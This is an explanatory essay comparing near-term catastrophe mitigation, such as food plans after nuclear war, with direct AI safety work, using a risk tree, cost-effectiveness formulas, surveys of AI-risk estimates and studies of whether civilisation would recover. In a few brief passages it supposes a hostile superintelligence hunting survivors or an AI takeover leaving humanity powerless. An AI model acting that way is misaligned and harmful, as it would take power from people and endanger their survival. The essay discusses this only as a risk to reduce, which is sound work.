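# Comparing near-term catastrophe mitigation with direct work on advanced AI as ways to reduce long-run risk

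## Two ways to reduce long-run risk

Some philanthropists, governments and researchers put money and effort into protecting humanity's long-run future. Some of this goes to catastrophe mitigation, which is work on near-term disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of food or electricity supplies. Some goes to direct AI work, which is technical, policy and governance work meant to make the arrival of advanced AI safe. Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people; many writers call it AGI (artificial general intelligence) or superintelligence. If a funder can spend $10 million on either plans to feed people after a nuclear war or AI safety research, which would do more for the long-run future?

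Long-run risk is the probability that humanity permanently loses most of the value its future could have had, and an existential catastrophe is an event that causes that loss. Extinction is the obvious case. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, follow the philosopher Toby Ord in also counting cases where people survive but can never escape a drastically worse state.

A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills or disrupts a large share of humanity without causing extinction. Definitions of "large" vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites two thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Covid-19 meets the lower threshold, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess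 deaths in 2020 and 2021. The higher threshold excludes both world wars and the 1918 influenza, each of which killed 5% of humanity or less, according to figures compiled by Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The Black Death is the only disaster on its list that qualifies.

### What the money buys

Catastrophe mitigation consists of prevention, which makes a disaster less likely, and resilience, which makes it less damaging. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which make DNA to order, practice prevention by screening orders for sequences from dangerous pathogens. The direct line between Washington and Moscow is also a form of prevention, because it gives leaders a chance to clear up a false alarm before anyone launches nuclear weapons.

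Resilience work prepares for disasters that prevention fails to stop. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a nonprofit, studies resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight or after other shocks to farming. Candidates include seaweed and sugar made from wood fibre. Another resilience project is to stockpile reusable respirators so that nurses and power-station crews could keep working through a pandemic much worse than Covid-19.

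Direct AI work is at least as varied. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to try to work out what it is doing and why. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and complexity of the tasks AI models can finish on their own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. Some projects belong on both lists. DNA screening, for example, also stops a customer who got the pathogen's design from an AI model.

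### Why the bigger risk does not automatically win

A funder deciding where to give the $10 million needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness of each option, which is how much the next dollar would reduce long-run risk. An extra dollar may barely reduce a large risk, so believing that AI is the larger danger isn't enough reason to spend the money on it.

In an invented example, the probability of existential catastrophe from AI is 10%, and $10 million of extra research removes one part in 100,000 of that risk, which lowers long-run risk by one in a million. Nuclear war contributes only 0.5%, but food planning has so little money that the same sum removes one part in 1,000 of that risk, which lowers long-run risk by five in a million. Food planning therefore reduces long-run risk more, although the risk it addresses is twenty times smaller.

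The calculation still depends on the size of the risk, and people disagree widely about that. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In the invented example, the food plans beat the research by a factor of 2.5 on the first figure and by more than 400 on the second. So the complaint in *Critical review of The Precipice* has some merit: calling a risk uncomfortably high and neglected isn't enough, and the estimate of its magnitude needs to be as accurate as possible. But the result depends just as much on the other inputs, one part in 100,000 and one part in 1,000, which nobody has measured.

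People's views about where additional money should go don't simply follow from their views about how large each risk is. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) disagreed substantially about how dangerous AI is. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that both groups nevertheless treated AI as a priority for additional resources.

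Another reason not to rank the two by how likely each is to kill everyone is that a catastrophe can alter long-run risk even if billions survive. Open Philanthropy argued this in an early post explaining its grants. For almost every hazard, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions is much more likely than one that kills everyone. Civilisation would probably recover fully from the lesser disaster, but there is some chance, highly uncertain, that it would not. Multiplying these two probabilities, Open Philanthropy guessed that the total danger to the long-run future from disasters with survivors is in the same rough range as the danger from outright extinction. Such a disaster could stall science for a long time, leaving humanity exposed to the next one, or it could weaken society enough for an authoritarian regime to take hold and later make its power permanent.

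The post treats AI as a possible exception and quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to explain why. People in stocked bunkers could outlast a pandemic or a nuclear winter, but a hostile superintelligence could go looking for them. If that is right, a 1% chance of an AI disaster threatens the long-run future more than a 1% chance of a nuclear one does. How much more depends on how often civilisation would recover from a nuclear disaster, and the post acknowledges how much guesswork that estimate involves.

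### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Funders who choose among whole problems often use three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is how little anyone spends on it already. With suitable units the three multiply into the quantity a funder wants:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

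The last factor is large when current spending is small. Ord estimates that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential risks, as reported in Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020). Growiec and Prettner call present spending on AI safety alarmingly low, because in their economic model a planner acting for all of humanity would pay heavily to avoid even a low probability of AI catastrophe. Both arguments favour spending more on existential risk in total, but they don't help much in deciding where the funder's $10 million should go. The planner is deciding how much society should give up for a safer arrival of AI, and the funder has already decided to give up the money.

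The three criteria also work better for comparing problems than for comparing projects, because they treat all work on a problem as having the same rate of return. Governments spend a great deal on nuclear weapons policy, which makes nuclear war look less neglected, but almost none of that money goes to planning for harvests after a nuclear war. Funding for AI safety is also uneven, since a laboratory has stronger commercial reasons to pay for research that makes its product more reliable than for research that would delay the product. A good project on a middle-ranked problem can easily do more good than a poor project on the top-ranked one. The criteria also score each problem separately, so they miss any effect that progress on one problem has on the value of progress on another.

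### Estimates of the risks, from 2020 to 2026

Most people start from the estimates in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord gave his personal probabilities of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years: about 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, and about 1 in 6 in total. The figure for nuclear war is the chance that such a war happens and permanently ruins the future, which is much lower than the chance of the war itself. Ord attached many warnings to these numbers, including one, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, that asks readers to treat them only as orders of magnitude.

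Since then the surveys have moved towards his figure for AI. AI Impacts, a research group, has polled researchers who publish at the main AI conferences since 2016. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance of something like human extinction from AI at 5%, though the median was 10% for one version of the question, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. The group ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with 1,580 usable responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

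The AI Impacts question covers only dangers from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the best recent source of figures for both AI and other dangers. It draws on a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026. The survey asked about any catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. It also asked respondents to imagine two worlds, one where AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

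| Estimate | What counts | By when | From AI | From any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | 10% | About 17% |
| AI Impacts survey, asked December 2024 (median) | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 10% | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid AI progress (median expert) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% | 15% |
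| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow AI progress (median expert) | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% | – |

The three 10% figures are for different events. An AI takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count toward Ord's and AI Impacts' figures but not the Forecasting Research Institute's. A failed takeover that killed a billion people before humans regained control would count toward the institute's figure, but perhaps not toward the other two.

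The institute also calculated, for each respondent, what share of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. The median expert's share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Medians can't be combined exactly, but a rough calculation leaves about five percentage points of risk from everything other than AI in both scenarios. Older forecasts suggest how that remainder might divide. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 4%, and of a biological one at 1.8%. Their nuclear figure is forty times Ord's 1 in 1,000. The two figures come from different people answering different questions, so the ratio isn't an estimate of anything, but much of the long-run case for catastrophe mitigation rests on wars that fall in that gap, killing a tenth of humanity or more but leaving the rest to carry on.

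Two more alarming estimates do not belong in the table. One is the judgement of a single insider, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The other is from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage.

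AI risk is hard to separate from other risks. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others considered the non-AI routes substantial dangers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews named malicious use, including biological weapons, as the main danger of the next ten years. A pandemic that someone engineers with an AI model's help could be classed as either an AI risk or a non-AI risk, and a funder who counts it as both will overstate the total.

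### Which comes first

Even with agreed probabilities, the funder couldn't work out the two benefits separately and pick the larger, because the events can happen in either order. If advanced AI arrives first and destroys humanity, nobody uses the food plans. If it arrives first and goes well, it may help prevent wars and pandemics or spread the means to cause them. If the nuclear war comes first, the food plans help immediately, but the AI research can't help until the world is again able to build advanced AI. The funder therefore has to compare the benefits across scenarios (possible courses of events), weighting each scenario by its probability.

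The other difficulty is that a near-term catastrophe would affect the development of advanced AI. A war severe enough to stop chip production would delay advanced AI, perhaps by decades, and might change which countries build it and how much they trust one another. It could also kill many of the people who understand today's safety research and destroy the records of it. In that case, the $10 million spent on research may have achieved very little, while the same sum spent on food may have kept alive the people who would have to redo it.

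## How to compare their effects across possible futures

A funder can compare food plans with AI safety research by drawing a tree of what might happen. At the first fork, a global catastrophe either comes before advanced AI or does not. If it comes, civilisation either recovers far enough to build advanced AI or never does. On every branch where people do build it, advanced AI either goes well or causes an existential catastrophe. Four probabilities describe the tree:

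- c is the probability of a global catastrophe before advanced AI arrives.
- u, the unrecovered share, is the probability that such a catastrophe ends in existential catastrophe before anyone builds advanced AI, for example because the survivors never rebuild.
- r_N is the probability of existential catastrophe from advanced AI if no global catastrophe came first.
- r_C is the probability of existential catastrophe from advanced AI after recovery from a global catastrophe.

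To find the probability of a whole branch, multiply the probabilities along it. Humanity avoids a global catastrophe and then loses its future to AI with probability (1−c)·r_N. It suffers a global catastrophe and never gets as far as advanced AI with probability c·u. It suffers one, recovers and then loses its future to AI with probability c·(1−u)·r_C. Long-run risk, L, is the sum:

L = (1−c)·r_N + c·[u + (1−u)·r_C]

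Suppose that c is 10%, u is 5%, r_N is 10% and r_C is 15%. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. AI without an earlier catastrophe then contributes 9.0 percentage points of long-run risk, failure to recover contributes 0.5, and AI after recovery contributes 1.4, so L is 10.9%.

The tree is simplified to make it easier to explain. A war that kills 11% of humanity and a pandemic that kills 90% can both count as global catastrophes, but u is surely higher for the pandemic. A funder who wants more detail can give each kind of catastrophe its own c, u and r_C and add up the branches. The tree also assumes that every civilisation that lasts long enough builds advanced AI, and it ignores any catastrophe after that. A collapse during the recovery raises u only if it is final. *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* is more flexible here because it lets civilisation move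 between states such as "preindustrial" and "industrial" and fall back more than once.

Dividing the outcomes of AI into good and bad is crude too. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the view that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and points out that people can influence the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. If that is right, two projects that lower L by the same amount may not be equally good. A civilisation that rebuilt under a harsh government after a war and then got through the arrival of advanced AI would count as a success in the tree, even if its future were much worse than it could have been without the war.

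### What each kind of work gains

Prevention lowers c by some amount d. That moves a probability of d from the branches with a global catastrophe, where long-run risk is u + (1−u)·r_C, to the branch without one, where it is r_N. The gain, meaning the fall in L, is the difference between the two:

gain from prevention = d·[u + (1−u)·r_C − r_N]

In the example, long-run risk is 19.25% after a global catastrophe and 10% without one. Lowering c by one percentage point therefore reduces long-run risk by about 0.09 points. The reduction is small because civilisation would probably have survived the catastrophe anyway, and because people who avoid it still face advanced AI.

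Resilience lowers u by some amount e. It helps only if the catastrophe happens, and the civilisation that it rescues must then survive the arrival of advanced AI:

gain from resilience = c·e·(1−r_C)

Halving u, from 5% to 2.5%, gains 0.21 points. The factor (1−r_C) matters little here, but if r_C were 90%, halving u would gain only 0.025 points. Survival probabilities multiply, so helping people through one danger is worth less when they are likely to die of the next. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* derives the best way to split a budget among several such dangers and compares it with the choices of 2,072 participants. Participants properly accounted for how well each risk responded to investment, but they gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

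Direct AI work lowers r_N by some amount a. If a global catastrophe comes first, part of the benefit may disappear along with the researchers and their records. The carry-over, k, is the share of the benefit that survives, so the same work lowers r_C by k·a:

gain from direct AI work = a·[(1−c) + c·(1−u)·k]

Lowering r_N by one point gains 0.90 points if nothing carries over and 0.995 if everything does. The funder's answer hardly depends on k in this example, because c, the chance that a catastrophe comes first, is only 10%. If c were 50%, the gain would range from 0.50 to 0.975, and the funder would have good reason to find out how much safety research could survive a war.

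With no carry-over, cutting r_N by one percentage point gains almost ten times as much as cutting c by one point, so prevention has to cost about a tenth as much per point to match direct AI work.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg give the nearest earlier formula, for a single risk, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020). They multiply the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, the probability that the catastrophe becomes global and the probability that a global catastrophe then kills everyone. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the risk of extinction, so they advise looking for the one that can be halved the most times, rather than the one that can fall by the most percentage points.

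The same rule holds in the tree if advanced AI poses no danger. Long-run risk is then c·u, or 0.5%, and halving either factor reduces it by 0.25 percentage points. If AI is dangerous, the rule no longer holds: halving c gains 0.46 points and halving u gains 0.21. Prevention gains more in this example because it also avoids the extra AI risk that follows a catastrophe, while resilience gains slightly less because some of the civilisations it saves later lose their future to AI. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between risks. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe global catastrophes as a risk factor, meaning that they weaken humanity's defences against other dangers. The tree represents this interaction as the difference between r_N and r_C.

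### When preventing a catastrophe raises long-run risk

Nothing in the prevention formula guarantees a positive gain. Suppose r_C is 5% instead of 15%, perhaps because the survivors of a war approach dangerous technology more carefully. Long-run risk after a global catastrophe is then 9.75%, slightly less than the 10% that the world faces without one. Taking a point off c now raises long-run risk, by 0.0025 points. The sign changes where the two risks are equal, at

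r_C = (r_N − u)/(1−u)

which is about 5.3% in the example. Above that value prevention lowers long-run risk, and below it prevention raises it.

This doesn't make a nuclear war desirable. L includes the war's deaths only through their effect on humanity's future, and most funders care about the people killed too. A change of 0.0025 points is also far too small to act on when all the inputs are guesses. But the condition shows how heavily the long-run case for prevention depends on r_C, which is hard to estimate.

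The sign of prevention's effect depends less on r_C if recovery is doubtful. When u is larger than r_N, the break-even value of r_C is negative, so prevention lowers long-run risk whatever r_C is. The sign is easiest to reverse for people who are very worried about AI. With r_N at 10%, r_C has to fall by almost half before prevention raises long-run risk. With r_N at 50% and u still at 5%, the break-even value is 47.4%, so prevention would raise long-run risk even if a second attempt at advanced AI were only slightly safer. If that second attempt carried a risk of 30%, each percentage-point reduction in c would raise long-run risk by about 0.17 points, a bigger effect than prevention had in the original example and in the opposite direction.

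Deliberately delaying advanced AI lowers total risk only under a similar condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) separates state risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, which accumulate for as long as humanity is exposed to them, from step risks, which come with a single transition such as the creation of superintelligence. Its guess is that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research (work on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On Toby Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 per century, nuclear war adds about 0.001 points a year. On these figures, delay lowers total risk as long as the other dangers together, chiefly new technologies such as synthetic biology, add less than a point a year.

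That result does not automatically apply to a delay caused by a war. The yearly one-point improvement comes from people doing research, and after a war there might be hardly any of them for decades. r_C could be well above r_N if lost research and mistrust between countries outweigh any extra caution among the survivors, or well below it if the caution outweighs them.

Resilience does not have this problem if it only lowers u. Its gain, c·e·(1−r_C), can never be negative, because a civilisation that would otherwise have been certain to lose its future gets some chance of keeping it. Here r_C is the value for the civilisations that resilience rescues. They may be poorer and more fragile than those that would have recovered without help, which would make the gain smaller but not negative.

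Real projects may do more than lower u. If stored food let survivors recover in a way that made advanced AI more dangerous on all the recovery branches, the harm could outweigh the benefit. In the example, a rise in r_C from 15% to about 17.2% would cancel the whole gain from halving u. Good food plans might also keep a war from becoming a global catastrophe by preventing the famine that would have killed most of its victims. This effect lowers c, so the funder should calculate it with the prevention formula, including the possible change of sign.

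### From effects to cost-effectiveness

To get marginal cost-effectiveness, the funder divides each of these gains by what it would cost to produce with the next dollars spent. Suppose, again only for illustration, that lowering r_N by one point costs $1 billion and that nothing carries over. The table shows the most that each of the other two projects could cost and still be as cost-effective as direct AI work.

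| Work | Change | Fall in long-run risk | Highest cost that matches direct AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI work | r_N from 10% to 9% | 0.90 points | $1 billion |
| Prevention | c from 10% to 9% | 0.09 points | About $100 million |
| Resilience | u from 5% to 2.5% | 0.21 points | About $240 million |

The costs can't be calculated from the tree. For most projects, they depend on someone's judgement of how much $10 million of research would lower r_N, or how much $10 million of food planning would lower u.

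Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, offers a way to make that judgement less arbitrary. The value of a little extra work on a problem is the probability that humanity will have to face it, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves it. He argues that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of success rises roughly with the logarithm of the total resources put into it. Each doubling then helps about as much as the one before, and the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total. The total should include everything people will put into the problem before they need the solution, not only what they have put in so far.

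This tends to favour work on dangers that may come early. If a nuclear war starts next year, the survivors will have only the food plans that exist by then, whereas a danger forty years away will get forty more years of work from other people. A second reason to prioritise early dangers is that a catastrophe in the meantime can wipe out the benefit of work that pays off late. The factor (1−c) in the formula for direct AI work accounts for this risk.

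Cotton-Barratt applied the method to a choice within AI safety, between preparing for human-level AI within 20 years and preparing for it 20 to 70 years away. He collected rough estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and used the medians. Early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but a unit of work done at the time was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the late case would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case came out about three times as valuable. When he instead assumed that work today attracts a proportional amount of work later, the late case came out about 1.5 times as valuable. He was hesitant to take either result at face value. For a funder comparing food plans with AI research, the answer may likewise depend on whether a grant only pays for some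 work or also draws other people into the field.

Ord had concluded a year earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, that some kinds of work are most valuable early and others late. He recommended putting more of the next decade's effort into choosing a direction and building up the field. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models a similar question mathematically. In it, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and decides how much to spend each year on research and on influence to maximise the probability that advanced AI goes well. Such a model could supply a value for *a*, the amount by which direct AI work lowers r_N, but it doesn't include the option of funding food plans instead.

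Diminishing returns also mean that the best use of the first million dollars may not be the best use of the hundredth million. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should go partly to each line of defence, since the cheap opportunities in any one of them run out. A small budget, which $10 million could well be, may run out before those opportunities do. The funder might then do best to spend all of it on one project, even though the world as a whole should pay for both kinds of work.

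All these comparisons measure gains in points of long-run risk without putting a value on a point, and people disagree sharply about that value. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, under a range of modelling assumptions. The intuition is that escaping one danger is worth less if another will probably follow. This could be a reason to spend less on both food plans and AI research. But if high risk reduces the value of both gains by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, and the funder needs only that ratio to choose between them.

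### Common errors

The most common mistake is to compare only the sizes of the risks. *A critique of The Precipice* criticizes Ord's book for putting much effort into estimating probabilities and hardly any into estimating tractability. When nobody knows which risks are more tractable, Ord recommends that the world divide its resources among them in proportion to how much each adds to total risk. The critique objects that he doesn't justify this principle and that the principle's apparent source states it only as a conjecture.

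The principle follows from logarithmic returns if each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of every risk. The next dollar spent on a risk then does good in proportion to the size of the risk divided by the money already going to it, and this is equal across risks when spending is proportional to size. But the rule applies to the world's total spending. If the world has not followed it, a funder adding $10 million would do the most good by funding the risk that is largest relative to its current funding. It is also doubtful that all risks are equally tractable. The critique suggests that AI risk may be harder to reduce than biological risk, because scientists understand pathogens fairly well but have no precise account of how AI would go wrong.

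It is easy to count the same loss twice. A world that avoids a global catastrophe still faces the 10% risk from AI, so prevention should be credited only with the difference between that and the 19.25% risk that follows a catastrophe. A point off c therefore gains about 0.09 points, and crediting prevention with the full 19.25% would roughly double that to 0.19. A funder can also overcount by adding up the gains from projects that protect against the same event. Halving c gains 0.46 points and halving u gains 0.21, but doing both gains 0.57 rather than 0.67, because some of the wars that the food plans would have helped people survive no longer happen.

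Treating the branches as independent means assuming that a global catastrophe leaves the danger from AI unchanged, so that r_C equals r_N, and that all of today's safety research survives. In the example, these assumptions halve the gain from prevention, to about 0.045 points for each point off c, and slightly overstate the gain from direct AI work. Disasters often interact in ways that the designers of safeguards did not foresee. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to the one where the planes collided, and the congestion ruled out the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

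Although the two kinds of work compete for money, success in one also makes the other more valuable. If researchers cut r_N from 10% to 5% and none of the benefit carried over to a world after the war, reducing c by one point would gain 0.14 points instead of 0.09, because a world that avoids the war would have a safer future. Prevention makes direct AI work more valuable because it raises the chance that the research survives until advanced AI arrives.

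*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) describes a different kind of interdependence. In its example, a society faces two disasters that are certain to happen, each of which would halve future consumption. The society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either one, and the cost is 35%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. But after paying to avert one disaster, it would give up only 33% of what remains to avert the other, so it does best by averting exactly one. This happens because projects this large change how rich the whole society is. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for small projects, and a $10 million grant is far too small to have this effect. The interactions in the tree work through probabilities, so they affect even the smallest grant.

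When inputs are uncertain, a subtler error is to average the ratio of two benefits instead of comparing their averages. Cotton-Barratt warns against this in a footnote. Suppose a funder thinks two theories are equally likely. On the first, the food plans gain 9 units and the research gains 1. On the second, the food plans gain 1 and the research gains 9. Each project gains 5 units on average, so they are equally good. Yet the ratio of food to research averages about 4.6, which seems to favour food, and the inverse ratio has the same average, which seems to favour research.

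Finally, people often compare the average effect of a dollar spent on one project with the marginal effect of a dollar spent on the other. Suppose each doubling of total spending on AI safety takes one point off r_N, and the total has grown from $1 million to $1 billion. That is about ten doublings, so each $10 million has removed 0.1 points on average. The next $10 million adds only 1% to the total and removes about 0.014 points. Someone who compared the field's average effect with a marginal estimate for food planning would therefore overstate the relative value of more research by a factor of about seven. The error can just as easily favour food planning, if its advocates quote what a first, cheap set of plans would achieve when new money would fund the tenth set.

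## Whether civilisation would recover from a global catastrophe

The unrecovered share, u, is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in existential catastrophe before anyone builds advanced AI. Everyone might die in the years after the disaster. Survivors might instead live for thousands of years without rebuilding industry, until an asteroid or a volcanic winter killed them. Or civilisation might partly recover before another war destroys it or a regime that nobody can remove takes over. If survivors rebuild fully and then mishandle advanced AI, the loss counts towards r_C, not u.

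Luke Muehlhauser argues for putting AI first because people in bunkers could outlast most disasters but not a hostile superintelligence. That argument is about whether anyone survives. Even if he is right, a few thousand survivors would have no industry, and u is high unless their descendants rebuild it. Anyone who thinks nearly all catastrophes short of extinction are recoverable therefore has to show both that enough people would survive and that they would eventually rebuild.

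### Whether anyone would survive

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) judged how likely each of three imagined catastrophes was to wipe out humanity within about a generation.

In the mildest scenario, half the world's people die but roads, power lines and the climate are unharmed. Rodriguez calls extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case. She doubts that civilisation would even collapse, which she defines as food, water, power and government failing nearly everywhere for more than six months. Four billion people could probably keep those systems running somewhere, and most of the experts she consulted agreed. If civilisation did collapse, leftover supplies would feed a shrinking number of survivors for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm, hunt and fish.

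In the next case, 90% of people die, infrastructure is in ruins and a nuclear winter or asteroid impact has chilled the climate. Rodriguez still thinks extinction is very unlikely. In the worst case, a war that includes biological weapons kills 99.99% of people and leaves 800,000, and she rates extinction "fairly unlikely". Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when between 8,000 and 80,000 people are left.

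These judgements are less surprising given that between 100 and 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, if the sexes were reasonably balanced, and that scattered survivors would not all suffer the same drought or epidemic. Suppose eight million people live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance rises to 45%, but Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that groups so large would nearly always die out.

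The arithmetic assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A run of failed harvests across a hemisphere would break that assumption, and Rodriguez acknowledges that the true risk is higher if the groups tend to fail together. Survivors might also lack skills that their ancestors had. The more than 100 fit, well-equipped explorers of the Franklin expedition slowly died in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit lived well. But between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects more than 50 million of them to survive the mildest catastrophe and still be able to feed themselves.

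### Whether the survivors would rebuild

The philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%, even after a catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people and left eight million alive. If a society that regains this technology nearly always goes on to build advanced AI, then u is less than 5% even for a disaster far deadlier than any in recorded history.

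In a second study, published in 2022, Rodriguez tried to estimate such a figure. She assumed the worst case, in which the survivors' descendants fall back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return within years if the climate is stable, because people invented it separately in several regions soon after the last glacial period ended 11,700 years ago.

Industrialisation is harder to judge because it has arisen independently only once. This is weak evidence that it is rare, because eighteenth-century Britain was already trading goods and ideas with much of the world, and its methods spread before anyone else could industrialise independently. Some historians think imperial Rome and Song China came close to industrialising. Others think Britain had an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages and a scientific culture. Rodriguez guesses that the right conditions arise about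 once in 10,000 years of farming, or once in 90,000 if Britain was very lucky.

She then estimates how much faster a second attempt would go. Scavenged materials and depleted resources together multiply the speed by 0.5 to 1.5, knowledge from books by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, surviving institutions and values by 5 to 10, and a possible aversion to technology by 0.9 to 1. Combined, these factors make rebuilding about 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take roughly 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on her pessimistic one.

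Rodriguez's results match a simple race between two chance events. If rebuilding takes T years on average and natural disasters cause extinction with probability h each year, the chance that rebuilding comes first is

chance of rebuilding = 1/(1 + h·T)

The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that h is below 1 in 870,000. At that ceiling, if T is 30,000 years, h·T is about 0.034 and the chance of rebuilding is about 97%. If T is near 100 years, the chance is 99.99%. These two figures are the ends of her headline range. She also tried h at 1 in 14,000, a very cautious ceiling based only on the record of *Homo sapiens*. This lowers the chance of rebuilding to between 81% and 99% on her best guess for T, and to between 32% and 93% on her pessimistic one.

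The weakest input is the factor of 5 to 10 for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the second attempt could be anywhere from about half as fast as the first to nine times as fast, and the bottom of the headline range drops from 97% to about 84%. The estimate also includes only natural causes of extinction. A partly recovered population might still have old weapons or be able to make new ones, and even a small yearly risk of extinction from these adds up over thousands of years.

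Rodriguez wrote the study between October 2019 and April 2020 and released it as an unfinished draft, warning that parts of it are probably substantially wrong. By 2022 she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than the draft implies.

Independent second opinions are also hard to find. Haydn Belfield, another researcher on global catastrophes, comes to similar conclusions in a book chapter that he summarises in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*. But Rodriguez drew on conversations with Belfield, and MacAskill advised her on the project. According to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, no university has a department for studying such disasters, and governments have little incentive to plan for a world in which almost everyone is dead.

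### Fuel, minerals and climate

Britain industrialised on coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the easily reached coal, oil and gas. Rodriguez thinks enough remains. The North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. This shows that the coal is within reach, but people with picks and carts might not be able to dig it at anything like that rate or get it to where they needed it. Charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal, could replace some of it, but making charcoal takes a lot of forest. Water wheels and windmills could drive generators. Researchers who fitted a generator to a traditional windmill got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little over half the energy that supports an average American.

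Minerals look like a smaller problem, at least for a first recovery. Survivors would need sulphur to make sulphuric acid for fertiliser and much else, and most of the sulphur in easily reached volcanic deposits is gone. They could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, but this would take more chemistry than their predecessors needed. Phosphorus for small farms can come from crushed bones, and larger phosphate deposits should last for centuries. Metals would be easier to get than before because ruined cities would be full of scrap.

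Climate changed Rodriguez's mind more than any other consideration. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to present levels. The remaining coal would not help survivors rebuild if they could not farm. Under the formula, a 300,000-year wait before rebuilding would leave only a 74% chance of success, even at the low natural extinction rate. In a nuclear winter, by contrast, survivors would need unusual food sources for a decade at most.

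Knowledge should survive better than fuel. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books can last for centuries in a dry climate. But people have lost skills even when working examples survived. Europeans mostly stopped building in concrete for well over a thousand years, although the Pantheon still stood in Rome. The Romans left few instructions, so libraries might prevent a similar loss, but surgery and experimental science are hard to learn from books. Small populations also tend to lose such skills, because few pupils outdo their teachers.

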